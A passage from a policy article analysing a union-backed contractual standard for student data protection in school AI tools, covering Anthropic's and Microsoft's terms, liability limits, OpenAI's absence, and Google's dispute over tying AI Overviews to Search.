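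Until then, she may be taking on more legal risk than she realizes. Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, the customer can be a school or, apparently, an individual teacher. The customer guarantees that it has the authority to treat Anthropic as a "school official" under FERPA, and must defend Anthropic against outside claims over what the customer typed in, unless the claim arises from Anthropic's own misconduct or breach. A district's lawyer can weigh those terms, and an addendum for public schools removes the duty to defend where state law forbids it. A teacher acting alone would be guaranteeing an authority that normally belongs to her district.

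### Automatic or on request?

The AFT says the Standard applies automatically to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. Modan also reported that the terms would apply to existing agreements, starting November 10. This would improve on Microsoft's arrangement, in which each district has to ask.

However, Anthropic's signed copy has the same opt-in wording as Microsoft's. It requires the company to make the protections available "upon request" within 90 days, which would be February 8, 2027, and the principles bind it only for customers who have opted in. Most likely, Anthropic has decided to do more than the contract requires. It could add the protections to the terms it uses with every district, so the AFT may well be right.

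A district should still get this in writing. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026) took effect on August 28, before the agreement, and doesn't mention the Standard. One sentence from Anthropic confirming that the Standard is part of the district's contract would be enough, and wouldn't require the company to change its practices if it already applies the terms to everyone.

If the terms are automatic, Anthropic may already have more districts under the Standard than Microsoft does, even though it is new to the school market. The AFT speaks of "thousands" of schools, while few districts had shown interest in Microsoft's terms by December.

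### A limit of $100

The Standard lets a district seek damages under its own contract, but Anthropic's K-12 terms limit damages to $100 or the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Claude for Teachers is free, so the limit for many districts would be $100. The terms also exclude indirect losses.

If a leak of pupils' essays cost a district $40,000 in staff time, lawyers and letters to families, the district could recover $100, unless state law or its data processing agreement with Anthropic allowed more. A district that wants more would have to negotiate a higher limit, and a customer that pays nothing has little bargaining power.

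Under the same terms, disputes go to a single arbitrator in San Francisco, with no jury and no class actions. For public schools, the addendum removes the arbitration clause where state law prohibits it and applies the law of the school's own state instead of California's. Either side can still ask a court for an injunction, which would be worth far more than $100 if Anthropic were training a model on pupils' work.

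Anthropic can also change the terms, normally on 30 days' notice. For public schools, it can't make material changes during the current order term unless both sides agree in writing, but renewing counts as accepting the changes. Someone in the district therefore has to reread the contract at each renewal.

### OpenAI has not joined

In September, Weingarten said OpenAI and Anthropic had "expressed willingness to do this kind of agreement" and that she hoped they would sign soon, according to Fortune. The union was still negotiating with both at the time. Anthropic signed two months later, but when the op-ed was published there was no public evidence that OpenAI had.

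The National Academy for AI Instruction's Standard says companies that cannot meet its requirements "are not eligible to serve the Academy", but OpenAI has pledged the Academy money and technical help. OpenAI can remain a funder without signing, because taking a donation is different from using the donor's software. If the talks fail, however, the Academy will have to decide whether its courses can keep using OpenAI's products.

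The Standard's ban on training AI models on school data is probably not the main obstacle to other companies accepting it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teachers in November 2025, it said that by default it would not train its models on what teachers shared there. That policy is weaker than the Standard's flat ban, but similar.

OpenAI has offered some customers better retention terms than the Standard requires. In 2025, its privacy terms for businesses and for ChatGPT Edu, its version for educational institutions, committed it to removing deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law required it to keep them. The Standard allows 180 days. The Standard's example of zero data retention is an OpenAI service.

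OpenAI may find it harder to accept the rules that go beyond its existing promises, such as paying for an independent study it can't control. Even if it signed, the rules would protect fewer pupils than the company's popularity suggests, because ordinary ChatGPT is a general-purpose product.

### Google's ultimatum

Google and schools are in a dispute over whether schools can refuse AI. Google's search engine now shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many results, and the company also offers schools its Gemini assistant. Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026) reports that the policy that set off the dispute barred K-12 schools from using Google Search unless they also enabled features such as these. A district like Los Angeles, which had disabled the summaries on school devices, could lose access to Google Search.

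At first, members of Congress from both parties complained. On October 28, Keith (2026) reported in *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* that Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked Google to explain its research. On November 9, Democratic Senator Ed Markey wrote to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Markey urged him to let schools turn off AI on pupils' accounts without losing Search, and asked for research on how the features affect students' mental health, according to EconoTimes' *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls* (2026). Markey said the policy put schools in an "impossible position" in CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy*.

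Two days later, students, teachers and parents protested across the street from a Google office in Chicago. On December 1, parents from eight states sued, asking a court to order Google to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products. The lawsuit goes much further than Markey's request, since it would also take Gemini away from schools that want it.

The letter from 39 Democrats went out the same day. Representatives Becca Balint, Greg Casar and Pramila Jayapal led it, according to Charles's *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (2026). They asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026) shows that they were concerned about competition as well as student safety.

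Competition lawyers call this kind of arrangement "tying", which means making customers who need one product take another as well. Part of the accusation is easy to support, because a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. It is harder to show that AI Overviews are a separate product. Google can argue that they are how a search engine works now, and that no law obliges it to maintain an older version for schools. The schools' best reply is that pupils used Google Search for two decades without AI Overviews.

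Microsoft once made a similar argument about building its web browser into Windows. In 2001 a federal appeals court declined to treat the bundling as automatically illegal and said judges should weigh the benefits of combining software against the harm to competition. Anyone investigating Google would probably have to do the same, so schools are unlikely to get a quick answer.

Google doesn't show ads in the core services of Workspace for Education, its package for schools, and it has said it won't use schools' data from those services to train its general AI models without permission. But Google has classed Search, the product at the center of this dispute, as an "additional service" outside the core terms, so its commitments to schools are weaker there.

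### Would Google's signature end the dispute?

The Standard probably wouldn't cover Google's AI Overviews even if Google signed it, because it explicitly excludes general-purpose search products. Gemini is harder to classify, as is Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Gemini is a general-purpose assistant, but Google could have trouble denying that the features it built for classrooms are educational products.

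The Standard requires a company to let districts turn covered products on or off by grade, age and use. A district could insist on disabling a covered Gemini feature for sixth graders. But the Standard doesn't forbid the company to take away something else in response, so Google could honor all ten principles and still tell the district that it can't have Search without AI.

The same gap exists in Microsoft's agreement. Microsoft currently lets districts leave Copilot Chat off, the choice Google's critics want. If Microsoft later made AI a condition of using Word, the Standard would be little help to districts.

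### Can voluntary signatures become a general rule?

The first two signatures, from Microsoft and Anthropic, are weak evidence that reluctant companies will follow. Microsoft says it had long supported these principles. Anthropic had ruled out training on Claude for Teachers conversations before it signed, and the AFT says the company had already committed to the principles. Neither company had to give up a business that depended on pupils' data, though signing still gave districts something to enforce.

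Hardly any districts have asked Microsoft for the terms, so its rivals don't yet have much reason to fear losing sales if they refuse to sign. Google is under far more pressure from parents and Congress than from the Standard. Parents and Congress mostly want less AI in schools, and signing wouldn't give them that.

School districts could press more companies to accept the rules. The text is public, so a district can copy the ten principles into its next request for bids and reject any company that won't accept them, including companies that have never dealt with the Academy. New York and Los Angeles together teach about 1.3 million pupils, less than 3% of the national total, but few education companies could afford to ignore both cities. Both districts are already reviewing their AI tools, so they have a good opportunity to add the requirement.

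A small district that runs on Google's software can't credibly threaten to leave, so it would do better to buy jointly with others. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a network of school systems and companies, already publishes a model contract with an optional clause that lets other districts in a state accept the terms one district has negotiated. Adding the Standard to that contract would spread it much faster than thousands of separate requests to Microsoft.

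But purchasing power gives districts little leverage over free products such as Google Search, Claude for Teachers and the basic version of ChatGPT, because there is no payment to withhold. When a pupil uses a personal account, the district isn't even the customer.

A law could cover all of these, which is the best reason to take seriously Weingarten's hope that the safeguards will one day be "embedded in law". It would bind Google and OpenAI without their consent, and no company could leave on 60 days' notice. The companies that signed would also no longer have to compete with rivals that avoid the cost. Weingarten said in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026) that the unions' agreement with Anthropic came "in the almost total absence of federal and state AI regulation". She overstates the gap in privacy law, but no federal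 law gives every district what Microsoft and Anthropic have promised.

Starting with a contract has some advantages. The parties can correct a badly drafted clause without waiting for Congress, and they can include details, such as encryption versions, that would soon be outdated in a statute. The drawback of negotiating with companies one at a time is that each can ask for exemptions, as Microsoft did for Speaker Coach. A legislature can grant exemptions too, but it has to do so in public and for every company in the same position.

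Copying the Standard into a statute word for word would not be enough, because districts would still have to opt in, ordinary chatbots and search engines would still be exempt, and a company could still limit damages to $100. It also would not resolve the dispute with Google. Legislators would need a separate rule that lets a school turn off a product's AI features and keep the rest, which is close to what Markey asked Google to do voluntarily.
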